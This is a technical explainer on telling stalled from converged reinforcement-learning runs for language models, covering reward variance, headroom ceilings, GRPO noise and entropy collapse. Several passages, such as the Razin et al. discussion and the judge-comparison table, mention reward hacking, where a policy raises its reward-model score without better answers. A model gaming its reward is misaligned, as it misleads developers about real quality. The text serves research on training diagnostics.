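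The researchers then trained with partial credit for each test case passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They switched back to the pass-or-fail reward from this checkpoint. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100%.

Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each. At a pass rate of 0.01%, only about one step in 13 would include a passing attempt. Someone reading the reward log would have had little reason to keep the run going.

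The earlier test of 128 attempts per puzzle could not have ruled out a pass rate that low. If it covered the family's 100 test puzzles, it produced 12,800 failures, which are compatible with an average pass rate of about 0.02%.

Longer training alone did not end the plateau, since the run without partial credit stayed flat. Partial credit did not always work either. On a harder problem family called PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose modestly and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. By contrast, the starting model could already solve some of the problems in a physics-simulation task, and the full-pass rate there jumped to 0.7 around step 200 with only the pass-or-fail reward.

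*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, tasks come in increasing lengths, and a large jump in difficulty produces a long stretch of near-zero reward followed by a rapid rise. During the flat stretch, reward on the longer tasks comes mainly from lucky guesses, which are uninformative. Training on the shorter tasks keeps improving the features that the longer ones need, even after reward on the shorter tasks has levelled off. This progress doesn't show up in the reward on the longer tasks until the policy begins to solve them.

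The most direct evidence on how long to wait comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They changed the games to control how often the model tried switching before reinforcement learning began.

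When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it. The researchers then gave 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times the original budget, and 15 learned the switch. Someone who had seen only the first 90 runs might have concluded that the model couldn't learn it.

The best predictor was the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If $q_j$ is the chance that a single attempt in group $j$ does so, and each group has $N$ attempts, the count is

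$$\sum_j \big[1-(1-q_j)^N\big].$$

A run with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% at 35 groups and 90% at 80. At a success rate of 0.1% and with groups of eight, reaching 35 expected successful groups takes about 4,400 groups. The threshold is specific to these puzzles and changed with the learning rate and optimiser, so it can't serve as a stopping rule for a large language model. The expected number of successful groups remained the best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch across 12 changes to the training recipe.

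The same experiments show risks in both waiting and restarting. In the runs that never found the rarest switches, training removed between a quarter and a half of the little probability the model had given those switches. Near the threshold, though, a single full-length run learned the switch in 9 of 10 cases, while splitting the same budget into eight restarts succeeded in only 3 of 10.

Whether a prompt counts as stalled therefore depends on the training budget as well as the prompt. If better completions exist and the policy produces one every few thousand attempts, training may recover given enough groups. If only outside sources produce them, more training probably won't help, although progress on related prompts can still change that. If nobody has found a better completion, we don't know whether there is room to improve, so we can't say whether the policy has converged or stalled.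 Ellison and colleagues show that prompts with similar early failure rates can respond differently to training. They ranked mathematics problems using a short trial run. The highest- and lowest-ranked quarters began with nearly the same chance of an all-wrong group, but during the main run that chance fell for the highest-ranked quarter and stayed high for the lowest.

### Setting a ceiling for open-ended tasks

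A request for a poem or personal advice has no known best answer, and a reward model's scale usually has no maximum. A practical ceiling is the median training reward of answers that people agree are high quality. To find these answers, people select the excellent ones for each prompt from the same few sources, without seeing the scores.

The median is safer than the maximum because the highest score rises with the number of answers, even if all the answers are equally good. If the scores of 20 equally good answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.09 above their average. A team using the maximum would mistake that noise for headroom.

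A KL penalty can make a run converge well below this ceiling. If the reference model writes the better kind of answer with probability $q$, switching to it entirely incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/q)$. For $q$ = 0.001 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which nearly cancels a 0.70 gain in reward, and the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty writes the better kind only about half the time. At $\beta$ = 0.2, it does so about 3% of the time.

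The ceiling also depends on who supplied the answers, so adding a new source, such as a specialist writer or a newer model, tests it. If people prefer the new answers and the reward model scores them higher, the old ceiling was too low. If people prefer them but their scores don't rise, adding more answers won't help, because the reward needs testing.

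## Third measurement: can the reward tell better from worse?

The first two measurements assume that the reward gives different scores to completions of different quality. If it doesn't, the measured spread is close to zero even when the policy's completions differ in quality, and a better completion from another source may show no headroom. Scoring more completions with the same reward can't reveal this problem, so people or an independent judge have to compare the completions directly.

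### How a reward misses a difference

On the median prompt from the opening example, the reward model ranked the functions correctly but scored them only 0.01 apart, which gave plain policy gradient a weak learning signal.

A gap between scores can also shrink after the reward model produces them. Some trainers pass raw scores through the logistic function, or clip them at a maximum, to keep extreme values from dominating an update. The logistic function turns raw scores of 0 and 2 into 0.50 and 0.88, but 5 and 7 into 0.993 and 0.999, so the same two-point gap becomes 66 times smaller for the higher pair. Clipping at 5 would remove that pair's gap entirely. Rounding can also erase small gaps, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, scores between 4 and 8 can differ only in steps of about 0.03.

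Rubrics hide differences in quality that are too small to change the grade. Suppose a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10, and the quality of a policy's answers averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 90% of answers then round to 7, and all eight answers in a group get the same mark 45% of the time. If the average were 7.5, on the boundary between two grades, the same variation would produce ties in fewer than 1% of groups. The share of tied groups therefore depends partly on where the grade boundaries lie.

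The weak point of a verifier is often its parser, the code that finds the final answer in the text. Verma describes an evaluation in which the model's thinking used up the 512-token limit before it reached a boxed answer. The parser fell back on a looser rule and picked up an intermediate number, so the model looked broken. He turned thinking off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model then scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 problems.

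That fault occurred during evaluation, but in training it would fail nearly every completion and look like a stall, as the length limit did in his first Countdown run. The fallback rule made the fault harder to find, because a parser that always returns some number has an extraction rate near 100%. Verma recommends a strict parser that returns nothing when the box is missing. Logging "no answer found" separately from "wrong answer" then exposes the problem immediately. He also compares answers by value, because a parser that compares text will reject 1/2 when the answer key has 0.5.

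A reward can also stay flat while quality falls. Verma trained a search agent with F1, here the word overlap between an answer and the reference, as its reward. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### An accurate reward model with small gaps

In 2025, Razin and colleagues tested whether ranking accuracy is enough to make a reward model useful for training. Human judgements of every policy would have been expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a substitute for human preference. They treated its scores as the "ground truth" that training was meant to raise.

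The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers relabelled its preferences with ArmoRM and used 80% of the data to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs (two completions sampled from this policy) and off-policy pairs (completions already in UltraFeedback).

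They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, so the model was still perfectly accurate, but it nearly erased the differences between scores on those prompts. To compare variances fairly, they rescaled each reward model's scores using their mean and standard deviation on 5,000 completions from the initial policy.

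| Reward used for training | Average reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with gaps reduced on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
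| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, using two completions per prompt, and repeated each run three times. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model, which had a variance of 0.111, raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models that had higher variance. In the first couple of epochs, even unmodified ArmoRM, which was the ground truth, did worse than one of the trained reward models.

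After one epoch, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the increase in the reward it supplied and 0.834 with the increase in ground-truth reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the ground-truth increase (−0.28 on on-policy pairs and −0.51 on off-policy pairs), partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model built to have small gaps between its rewards. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the ground-truth increase, with a correlation of 0.940. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the trained reward rises, and accuracy affects how much of that rise also appears in the ground-truth reward.

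The 0.834 is imprecise because it comes from only six reward models, one of them made to be extreme. Its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Three repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B varied the fine-tuning data and the stand-in for human preference. In these, the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39, while the correlation between variance and gain in the trained reward was 0.94, 0.66 and 0.89. So there is fairly strong evidence that variance predicts progress on the training reward, but weaker evidence that it predicts real improvement.

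The KL penalty probably also slowed progress. With a penalty strength of $\beta$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the odds of the better of two completions by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. These runs used $\beta=0.05$, so a gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about $5\times10^8$, but a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.02. Longer training could therefore hardly have helped on the prompts with reduced gaps.

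### Why accuracy does not guarantee speed

Razin and colleagues also prove the point for a simplified policy in which every completion has its own logit and prompts share no weights. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models:

- One ranks every pair correctly, but all its scores lie between 0 and $1/T$. The reward standard deviation is then at most $1/T$, and the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $T$. Since $T$ can be as large as one likes, so can the time.
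- The other gives a single good completion a score of 1 and ranks all the others wrongly, with scores near zero. The time needed is at most proportional to one over the starting probability of the good completion.

For example, suppose a policy writes four completions, A, B, C and D, each a quarter of the time, and their quality increases from A to D. An accurate reward model scores them 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. An inaccurate one scores D 1 but reverses the rest, giving A 0.003, B 0.002 and C 0.001, so it ranks only three of the six pairs correctly. The gradient on D's logit is D's probability times its advantage, or 0.0004 under the accurate model and 0.19 under the inaccurate one, about 500 times as much.

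A version of the theorem holds for almost any level of accuracy. At each level, some reward models make training fast and others make it slow, so accurate reward models are not worse in general. Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, which draws several completions and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of completions affects that choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the gaps between its scores.

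### The best reward model depends on the policy

Another theorem in the same paper compares two reward models that each give a high score to a different good completion and the same low score to everything else. If a policy sometimes generates the first completion but almost never the second, training is fast with the first reward model and arbitrarily slow with the second. The result reverses for a policy that sometimes generates the second completion but almost never the first. Both policies can start with the same mean true reward, so their initial quality doesn't explain the difference.

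In practice, no public reward model was best for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four of them, chosen for their different scores on RewardBench, a ranking benchmark. The last three columns give each policy's increase in ground-truth reward:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B after SFT | Llama-3.2-1B after SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
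| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance and the largest rise in its own score for all three policies, but never the largest rise in ground-truth reward. Training on a reward model with high variance but poor accuracy mostly raises that model's score rather than ground-truth reward.

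The same four reward models gave Llama-3.2-1B variances of 0.50 to 0.64 after SFT, but only 0.26 to 0.34 for the more heavily trained Instruct version. The Instruct model's completions may be closer in quality, or the reward models may be worse at separating good answers from very good ones, and we can't tell which from the variance alone. Either way, a reward that separated completions well at the start of a run may no longer do so at the plateau, so the test needs completions from the current checkpoint.

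All of these results are from early training. The main runs lasted six epochs, each covering only half the prompts. With a less accurate reward model, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could then fall because of *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward-model score without improving its answers.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in GRPO runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model. Chat benchmark scores peaked before the third epoch and then fell. Language models graded the responses, and the paper promotes a competing method, but the pattern agrees with the earlier results. A steep reward curve therefore doesn't prove that the reward measures quality.

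### When GRPO magnifies noise

The runs with reduced gaps used RLOO, which leaves a small gap small, whereas GRPO's normalisation would largely undo the reduction. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the public reward models, not with the altered version of ArmoRM. Going by its formula, GRPO should cope with tiny gaps as long as they are accurate.

If the reward gaps are not accurate, GRPO can keep changing the policy on a prompt that has already converged. On the boiling-point prompt, suppose the policy uses two wordings of "100 °C" equally often, and the reward model scores one 0.40 and the other 0.41. Plain policy gradient raises the second wording's logit by 0.0025. GRPO with groups of eight raises it by about 0.46, as much as it would if the scores were 0.2 and 0.9. The policy would soon settle on the second wording, and the mean reward would rise by only 0.005.

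Calling such a gap "noise" can be misleading, because most reward models give the same text the same score every time. Their errors depend on the wording, so they don't average out over repeated samples, and the policy can learn them.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by writing each reward as true quality plus an error. If quality varies within a group with standard deviation $\sigma_f$ and the errors with standard deviation $\tau$, independently of quality, the share of the reward variance due to error is

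$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_f^2+\tau^2}.$$

GRPO rescales the total reward variance to 1 whatever its size, so error accounts for the same share of the variance in the advantages. With $\tau=0.05$, that share is 6% if quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, 50% if the standard deviation is 0.05, and 100% if the completions are equally good.

The same paper has the most direct evidence from language models. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved results where rewards were dense and noisy, as reward-model scores are. It had little effect in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, where differences in reward are real.

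*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this theoretically by deriving a minimum error for GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance. With the same amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this minimum. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the higher-scoring completion gets +1 and the other −1 even if their scores differ only by chance.

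One wrong score can also distort the advantages of a whole group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, but that changing one reward affects every advantage. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of eight completions a very high score, the other seven all get nearly the same negative advantage, even if they differ in quality.

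Small side rewards cause a similar problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that earn a little extra reward for predicting what they will observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences in reward came from the prediction reward, and normalisation scaled them into advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative. The advantages could grow this large because the groups pooled up to 200 individual steps.

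None of these studies observed continued GRPO training on a prompt whose completions had already been shown to be equally good. The formula implies that converged prompts drift in this way, and the normalisation experiment supports this indirectly.

### Comparing near-tied completions

The test is a blind comparison on 200 prompts where the policy's completions score nearly the same, for example within 5% of the reference spread from the first measurement. For each prompt, two judges independently compare two sampled completions, shown side by side in random order without their scores. Each judge must pick the better one, even when they see little difference. Using one pair per prompt keeps the results independent.

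How often the first completion wins is useless for measuring whether the reward can tell better from worse. The order within each pair is random, so the first completion wins about 50% of the time even if one completion in every pair is excellent and the other is terrible.

Two other numbers are informative. One is how often the two judges agree. If each picks the better completion with probability $q$, they agree with probability

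$$q^2+(1-q)^2,$$

which is 50% when they are guessing and 82% when $q$ is 0.9. The other is how often the higher-scoring completion wins, which shows whether the small gaps contain any information about quality.

On a prompt like the median one, two of the four functions are correct, so a random pair contains one correct and one faulty function two-thirds of the time. Suppose each judge spots the correct one 95% of the time and guesses when both functions are of the same kind. The judges would then agree on about 77% of all pairs, even though the first function wins 50% of the time. On the boiling-point prompt, they would agree about half the time.

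With 200 comparisons, the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points for either number:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx 0.07.$$

| Judges agree | Higher-scoring completion wins | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | The judges see no difference in quality, and the small gaps are probably noise |
| Well above 50% | About 50% | The completions differ, but the reward misses the difference |
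| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | The reward ranks them correctly, but its gaps are small |
| Well above 50% | Well below 50% | The reward favours the worse completion, which suggests reward hacking |

Agreement is less sensitive than the win rate. If each judge picks the higher-scoring completion 65% of the time, they agree only 54.5% of the time, which is too close to 50% to distinguish with 200 pairs. Detecting that much agreement reliably would take at least 470 pairs. A 65% win rate is clearly above 50%, so it shows that the reward can tell better from worse even when agreement looks like chance. If the scores are equal, as they often are with a verifier, there is no higher-scoring completion, so only agreement can be measured.

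Even the first row of the table doesn't prove that the policy has converged on a prompt. Four equally long-winded summaries of a complaint are equally good, but the policy has stalled on that prompt. When completions are equally good, the reward isn't missing a difference between them, but the headroom estimate is still needed to show whether better ones exist.

A result near 50% could also mean that the judges are unreliable. You can check for this by mixing in 50 pairs with a known difference, such as a sound answer and the same answer with a serious error added. If the judges can't pick out the sound answers, their other verdicts are weak evidence.

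Judges can also agree for the wrong reasons. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges have known biases towards length and style. An automatic judge should compare each pair in both orders, and it helps to check whether the result holds among pairs of similar length. The judge should not share a base model or training data with the reward model, or the two may make the same mistakes.

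The same comparison can resolve the near-ties from the headroom test, where 12 of 50 answers from a stronger model scored within 0.05 of the policy's mean. Here the win rate is informative because one answer in each pair always comes from the stronger model and the other from the policy. If people prefer the stronger model's answers 75% of the time, the reward doesn't reflect a real improvement. But with only 12 comparisons, the margin of error is 28 percentage points. Collecting 200 near-ties at the same rate would take about 830 prompts.

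### Measuring noise with paraphrases

Rewording a completion without changing its content should leave its score almost unchanged. The spread of scores across paraphrases therefore estimates $\tau$, the part of the reward that depends on wording alone.

This measurement starts with one completion for each of 50 prompts. Another model writes five paraphrases of each completion, and a person checks a sample to make sure the meaning survived. The reward model then scores all 250 paraphrases. The result is the square root of the average variance of the five scores for each prompt, and it has a sampling error of about 5%. The calculation leaves out the original completions because the paraphrasing model may have a style that the reward model scores differently.

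The comparison that matters is with the reward standard deviation across the policy's own completions. Suppose that is 0.005:

- If the paraphrases vary by 0.001, wording accounts for about 4% of the variance. The remaining differences reflect content, and the pairwise test can show whether they reflect quality.
- If the paraphrases also vary by 0.005, wording alone could explain all of the spread. With GRPO, the prompt may be training the policy on noise.
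- If the paraphrases vary by more than 0.005, the policy's completions are probably close to one another in wording, and their scores say little about how the reward model would treat other answers.

If a task depends on style, as poetry does, a paraphrase changes the quality as well as the wording, so the test will overestimate the noise.

The equivalent check for a verifier is to submit the same right answer in several forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and a LaTeX fraction, along with some wrong answers. Every form of the right answer should pass and every wrong answer should fail. Program tests also need to be checked against faulty solutions. A median function that fails on lists of even length would have exposed the gap in the test suite.

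### Do benchmarks test ties?

Most reward-model benchmarks test whether a model scores a better answer above a worse one, but not how it scores equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by introducing a set called Ties, which contains 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. These are questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

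The Ties score combines two checks. Every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose red, green and blue score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 0.60. The margin of 0.20 exceeds the 0.03 spread among correct answers, so the reward model passes both checks. If red scored 0.65 instead, the reward model would still rank every correct answer above brown, but it would fail the second check because the margin of 0.05 would be smaller than the spread of 0.18.

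Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on Ties range from about 67 to 91 out of 100. The model with the highest overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while a model averaging 80.5 scored 90.6.

Later work hasn't made such tests standard. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes five benchmarks it uses and mentions ties only for RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 but leaves out the Ties set because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting.

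A good Ties score wouldn't rule out either error on a flat run. Both checks compare gaps with other gaps, so multiplying all the rewards by 0.001 wouldn't change the result, and a reward model with tiny gaps could get full marks. A good Ties score also doesn't protect a converged prompt under GRPO. If all eight completions name a correct colour, the group has no wrong answer to compare them with, and GRPO scales the 0.03 spread among correct answers up to full-size advantages.

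## Fourth measurement: does the model still vary its answers?

Even a perfect reward function can't give different scores to identical completions. A prompt's rewards can be equal because the policy writes nearly the same text every time, or because it writes different texts that earn the same score. The reward log looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the completions.

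Suppose two policies each make eight attempts at a maths problem whose answer is 42, and every attempt fails. The first policy answers 36 every time, with the same working. The second tries several methods and answers 36, 40, 41, 36, 48, 30, 44 and 39. A verifier gives all the attempts zero. A finer reward, such as one with partial credit for correct steps, would probably give the second policy's attempts different scores from one another and restore a learning signal. The first policy's attempts would all get the same partial credit, so there would still be no signal.

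### Four combinations of reward and variety

Prompts with almost no reward spread fall into four cases:

| | Varied text | Near-identical text |
|---|---|---|
| **High reward** | The policy can write several good answers and has probably converged, unless the reward misses faults. A finer reward could still rank the answers. | The policy has probably converged on one text. That suits a factual question but not a request for a poem. |
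| **Low reward** | The policy has stalled, or the reward misses differences in quality. A finer reward has differences to work with. | The policy has stalled and its samples offer nothing to compare. A finer reward alone won't help. |

A reward counts as high or low relative to the ceiling from the headroom test. The boiling-point prompt belongs at the top right, since "100 °C" leaves little room for variety.

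The complaint prompt could belong in either column of the bottom row. Its summaries are all five sentences long, but one might have 90 words and another 110. A per-word penalty would then give the shorter one a higher reward and start to move the policy towards shorter summaries. If the policy wrote the same summary every time, every completion would receive the same penalty and the policy would not change.

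### How to measure variety

The completions from the first measurement are enough for this one too. The most common measure is *token entropy*. At position $t$ of a completion, it is

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Trainers usually log the average over all positions, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A token the policy is certain of has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two tokens has 0.69.

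A model's answers can vary widely even when its average entropy per token is low. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K settled at about 0.11 nats per token, in answers of about 130 tokens. That adds up to about 14 nats per answer, as much as an even choice among a million texts. If a policy chooses evenly between two methods at a single token and is certain of the other 999, its average entropy is only 0.0007 nats per token, although it writes two different solutions. Conversely, free choice among synonyms raises entropy without changing the content.

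Counting distinct final answers gets closer to what a verifier checks. The two policies above gave one and seven distinct answers. The count grows with the number of samples, so the share of pairs that agree is easier to compare across probes. All 28 pairs agree for the first policy, and one of 28 agrees for the second. Comparing final answers misses different methods that lead to the same answer, and it exaggerates variety when one method produces many answers through arithmetic errors. Open-ended text has no final answer to count, so a person or another model would have to group completions by meaning.

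*Self-BLEU* measures how much completions overlap in wording. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each completion against all the others for the same prompt and averages the results, so a high value means the completions are worded alike. It can miss small but important differences, such as the one between "The answer is 17" and "The answer is 71". It can also rate paraphrases of one idea as varied, or different solutions as similar because they share stock phrases. The score also rises with the number of samples, because each completion has more texts to match.

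Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared entropy with measures of overlap during GRPO training. One of these, n-gram diversity, divides the number of unique word sequences by the total for each length from one to five words, then multiplies the five ratios. Its rank correlation with entropy averaged 0.88 across four training settings. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to how varied the wording is over a run, though the result doesn't extend to variety of method.

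Entropy should be logged for each prompt, because a batch average of 0.3 nats could come from prompts that all have 0.3, or from half with 0.6 and half with 0.

### Does falling entropy limit the reward?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked token entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with verifiers on mathematics and code. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. In each run, validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

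$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the run. Setting $H$ to zero gives a predicted ceiling of $b-a$. Suppose accuracy is 30% at an entropy of 1 nat and 45% at 0.5 nats. Then $a$ is 0.14, $b$ is 0.68 and the ceiling is 54%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit, a change proportional to the token's advantage. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages. Verma describes the result as a feedback loop in which training reinforces successful attempts, the policy explores less, and it then finds fewer new successes to reinforce.

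Reinforcing a rare completion with a high advantage raises entropy instead. In the stalled four-completion example, entropy would rise from 1.11 to 1.39 nats as D becomes as likely as A, B and C, and fall only once D becomes more likely than they are. Entropy can therefore rise as a stall ends.

The formula describes runs with no measures to keep entropy from falling. It doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, since a smooth curve can easily fit two quantities that both change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues also removed prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so rewards varied within every group they trained on, and their plateaus can't be due simply to equal rewards within those groups.

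The ceiling also depends on the training method. Cui and colleagues propose two ways to restrain the updates that reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov switches some of them off, and KL-Cov penalizes them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO when GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2% and 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

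Other studies support parts of this account. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) finds the same two stages, in which performance first rises rapidly as entropy falls, then plateaus with small gains. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that faster entropy collapse generally goes with worse test performance.

The claim that a policy must give up entropy to gain accuracy has less support. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy term to hold a 7-billion-parameter model near its starting entropy of 0.37 nats. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO, whose entropy fell to 0.02 nats. In the same study, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did not improve on plain GRPO's average accuracy (they reached 45.0% and 43.5%), but they raised pass@64 from 71.3% to 75.8% and 74.4%, respectively. For this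 model, higher entropy increased the range of problems it could sometimes solve but hardly affected its average accuracy.

A policy can also keep improving at low entropy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 nats in the first 120 steps, and the paper reports that accuracy kept rising over the remaining 80. The evidence is mixed, because only one of the two runs ended at its best accuracy, while the other finished 3.3 points below its peak. In a more extreme case from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the final 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500.

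*CE-GPPO* (2025) found that keeping entropy fairly stable worked best. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse quickly once its entropy fell below a certain level, and a 7-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain when its entropy rose early in training.

Researchers also disagree about which updates lower entropy. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* attributes most of the early fall to incorrect samples. Jin and colleagues attribute it to tokens with positive advantages. When they trained only on positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats, compared with 0.88 nats when they trained only on negative ones. This is strong evidence for their claim in their own set-up, though removing half the updates also changes the rest of the run.

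Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the clipping limits still pushed a model's entropy up or down when it was trained on random rewards. A falling entropy curve is therefore not evidence that the policy has found better answers.

### Low entropy or low pass rate?

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a cycle in which low entropy leaves most groups with equal rewards, which removes the gradient and keeps the policy where it is. In a policy that had gone through 5.8 epochs of SFT before GRPO, token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats between steps 50 and 200. Over the same steps, the pass rate fell from 8.5% to 2.0% and pass@10 from 52.7% to 17.6%.

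The reported pass rates suggest that the policy was not repeating itself. If it wrote the same answer to a prompt every time, pass@10 would be about 2%, the same as the pass rate. The measured pass@10 was 17.6%, close to the maximum of 18.3% for ten independent samples with an average pass rate of 2.0%. The samples for a prompt must therefore have differed enough for some to pass and others to fail, at least under the evaluation's sampling settings.

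The low pass rate is enough to explain the equal rewards. At 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, however varied they are. The cycle also wasn't final, since pass@10 recovered to 33.1% by step 400. Comparing pass@k with the pass rate is a useful check on any verifier run because it needs only the stored rewards.

### Why certainty about a wrong answer stops learning

If a policy always gives the same wrong answer, that answer's reward is the mean reward, so its advantage is 0. Every other answer has a probability of 0. The gradient for each logit is probability times advantage, so it is zero for every answer. This policy is therefore a *stationary point*, where the gradient gives no direction to move in even if another answer would earn far more.

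A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a real policy can only come close to this point. Any remaining probability on the right answer grows under the exact gradient, but very slowly. In the earlier pass-or-fail model, a prompt that started at a pass rate of 0.1% took about 506 units of time to reach 50%.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a general bound for a simplified softmax policy in which every token has its own logit after every possible text. The gradient's length is at most twice the entropy summed over the positions in a completion. Low entropy therefore guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when entropy is high. The stalled four-completion policy, for example, has an entropy of 1.1 nats, which allows a gradient length of up to 2.2, but its actual gradient length is 0.0008.

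Shen also limits how far a policy with a small gradient can be from the best reward. For one prompt with one-token completions, the gap is at most the length of the gradient divided by the probability of the likeliest best completion. The two four-completion cases have gradients of the same length, but the limits are very different:

- In the stalled case, the best completion is D, with a probability of 0.001. The limit is 0.0008/0.001, or 0.8, and the true gap is 0.7.
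- In the converged case, A, B and C are the best, each with a probability of 0.333. The limit is 0.0008/0.333, or about 0.002, and the true gap is about 0.001.

A small gradient is evidence of convergence only if the policy already writes a best answer fairly often, and a flat reward curve doesn't show whether it does.

The policy's confidence doesn't settle whether it has converged or stalled either. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average token probability of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between the two averages. Adding a term that pushed entropy down made this overconfidence worse.

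### Proposed signs of healthy convergence

In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce ASPO, a variant of GRPO that gives larger updates to tokens in successful answers whose probability has fallen behind. They also propose signs for distinguishing healthy convergence from a local optimum, where training has settled on a mediocre policy that small changes don't improve. One sign is the clip ratio, the share of tokens whose probability has moved far enough for clipping to apply.

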